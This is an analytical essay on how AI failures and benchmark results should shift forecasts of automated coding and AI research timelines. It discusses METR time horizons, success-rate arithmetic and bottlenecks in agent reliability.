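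A single failure can be strong evidence against a claim that dangerous failures are rare. If a system's rate of dangerous failure is one in 100,000, there is a 1% chance of seeing at least one in its first 1,000 uses. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 63%. Seeing at least one in those 1,000 uses would therefore favour the higher rate by more than 60 to 1. This calculation works only if someone counted the uses, because a dangerous failure in the first billion uses would be unsurprising even at the lower rate.

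Human oversight lowers the reliability an agent needs. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but would be unacceptable working alone. Programmers could check the code that coding assistants wrote, so the assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. If an agent sends refunds without approval, nobody is there to catch its mistakes, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the τ-bench tests.

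Some forecasts depend only on the best result from many attempts. A mathematician who can check proofs easily needs just one correct proof, however many attempts fail. The same is true of some kinds of misuse. If an AI has a 1% chance of writing a working cyberattack on each attempt, someone who can try 500 times in private has about a 99% chance of getting at least one, so the high failure rate isn't reassuring. Failures do provide some protection when each attempt is expensive or exposes the attacker, because someone limited to five attempts would have only about a 5% chance.

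A system can be dangerous because its abilities are uneven. Coey describes an AI that is good at explaining biological weapons and bad at judging whether the person asking means harm. Its failure at the second task makes its success at the first more worrying, so a critic would be wrong to cite that failure as reassurance.

### What has changed forecasters' minds

Published forecasts rarely list the results that would refute them, but some forecasters explain which evidence changed their estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had continued the fast trend in METR's time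 horizons, which led him to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. If the next few models had fallen below the trend, the same method would have made the date later.

He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Being impressed is a weak reason unless the forecaster can say what the model did that made the old requirement look too high. A skeptic could just as easily raise the requirement after an unimpressive mistake.

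The requirement also has to be tied to a particular measure. Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026, the best 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmarks was 26.7 hours. His central estimate for real work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach one working year, or about 2,000 hours, in 22 months on the first measure and in four years on the second. But Kokotajlo set his one-year requirement for METR's relatively tidy tasks, and a much shorter horizon on messy real work might be enough. Critics who apply that requirement to OpenAI's internal figures would be counting the messiness of real work twice.

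By August, the group had become less sure of the link between time horizons and an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they extrapolate the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1. For instance, a rise from 1.5 times normal speed to twice normal speed counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1. A stalled speed-up would then count against the forecast even if time horizons kept growing, so this method better tests whether the measured skill is useful.

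Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides a forecast into links and says how far the evidence moved his estimate of each. The forecast is about whether AI that automates AI research would make progress accelerate until it reached superintelligence. For that to happen, more capable AI must provide more research labour, the labour must increase total research effort, and the effort must produce still more capable AI. He raised his estimate of the first link a lot, the second somewhat and the third only a little.

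Some economists doubt the second link because they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the strong version of that view, because progress became roughly twice as fast while computing power grew no faster than before. A shortage could still emerge later, and some new algorithms may work only at larger scales. Davidson's second link would be in doubt if labour kept growing and progress slowed anyway, but not if an agent failed an ordinary coding task.

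The evidence on this link is hard for outsiders to assess. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he had expected something like METR's result. Depending on what a forecaster predicted beforehand, the same finding can be anything from almost uninformative to decisive.

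Forecasters can also overcorrect. After Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, Cotra guessed in March that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra, from its revised tasks, is closer to the top of her January range than to 100 hours. She still put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at about 10%, because AI seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity. METR's newer tests of judgment address that doubt more directly than another coding score would.

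Even a missed deadline may be weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Suppose a skeptic gives it 5%. Its failure to arrive by then would favour the skeptic by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, while its arrival would favour the forecasters by a factor of 7 to 13. Public bets have the same limitation if they record only who won.

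### Two failures compared

For a failure to change a forecast, the forecast first has to specify the work, the date, the required success rate and the amount of human help. The failure should also concern the best current models. It then gives a reason for revision in any of these cases:

1. **The curve is falling short.** The best models score below a prediction interval that the forecaster fixed in advance.
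2. **A bottleneck isn't clearing.** Models often fail a task that the work can't do without, nobody else can take the task over or catch the errors, and the success rate isn't rising fast enough to meet the date.
3. **Errors are too dangerous.** The work allows almost no serious failures, and testers or users have seen more than the required rate would predict.

The car wash answer meets none of these conditions for a forecast about automated research. It is one question that people shared because models got it wrong, and automated research doesn't depend on answering it. The failure would matter more to a forecast that a household assistant will soon run errands unsupervised, but even then the useful figure would be the failure rate on a representative sample of errands.

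OpenAI's figures for its own agents include a much more relevant failure. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. AI companies need inference code to run their models, so this could be a bottleneck. If a project consisted of four tasks with a 79% success rate and one with a 25% success rate, agents working alone would complete about 10% of such projects. If an engineer who succeeded 95% of the time took over the harder task, 37% would be completed.

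How much this failure matters depends on the forecast. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so engineers could write the inference code. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, which would leave no engineers to write the code. But their forecast relies heavily on evidence from Anthropic, whose agents may be better at this work than OpenAI's.

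One measurement can't show whether the bottleneck is clearing, but a forecaster can say in advance what success rates to expect if it is. Suppose success on these tasks falls with task length as gradually as it does for Opus 4.6, and horizons double every 3.6 months. The odds of success should then double about every six months, taking the success rate from 25% in November 2026 to 40% in May 2027, 57% in November 2027 and 68% by March 2028. If OpenAI's best agents attempted 100 new tasks of the same kind in May 2027 and succeeded at only 25, that result would be nearly 150 times as likely if the success rate had stayed at 25% as if it had risen to 40%.
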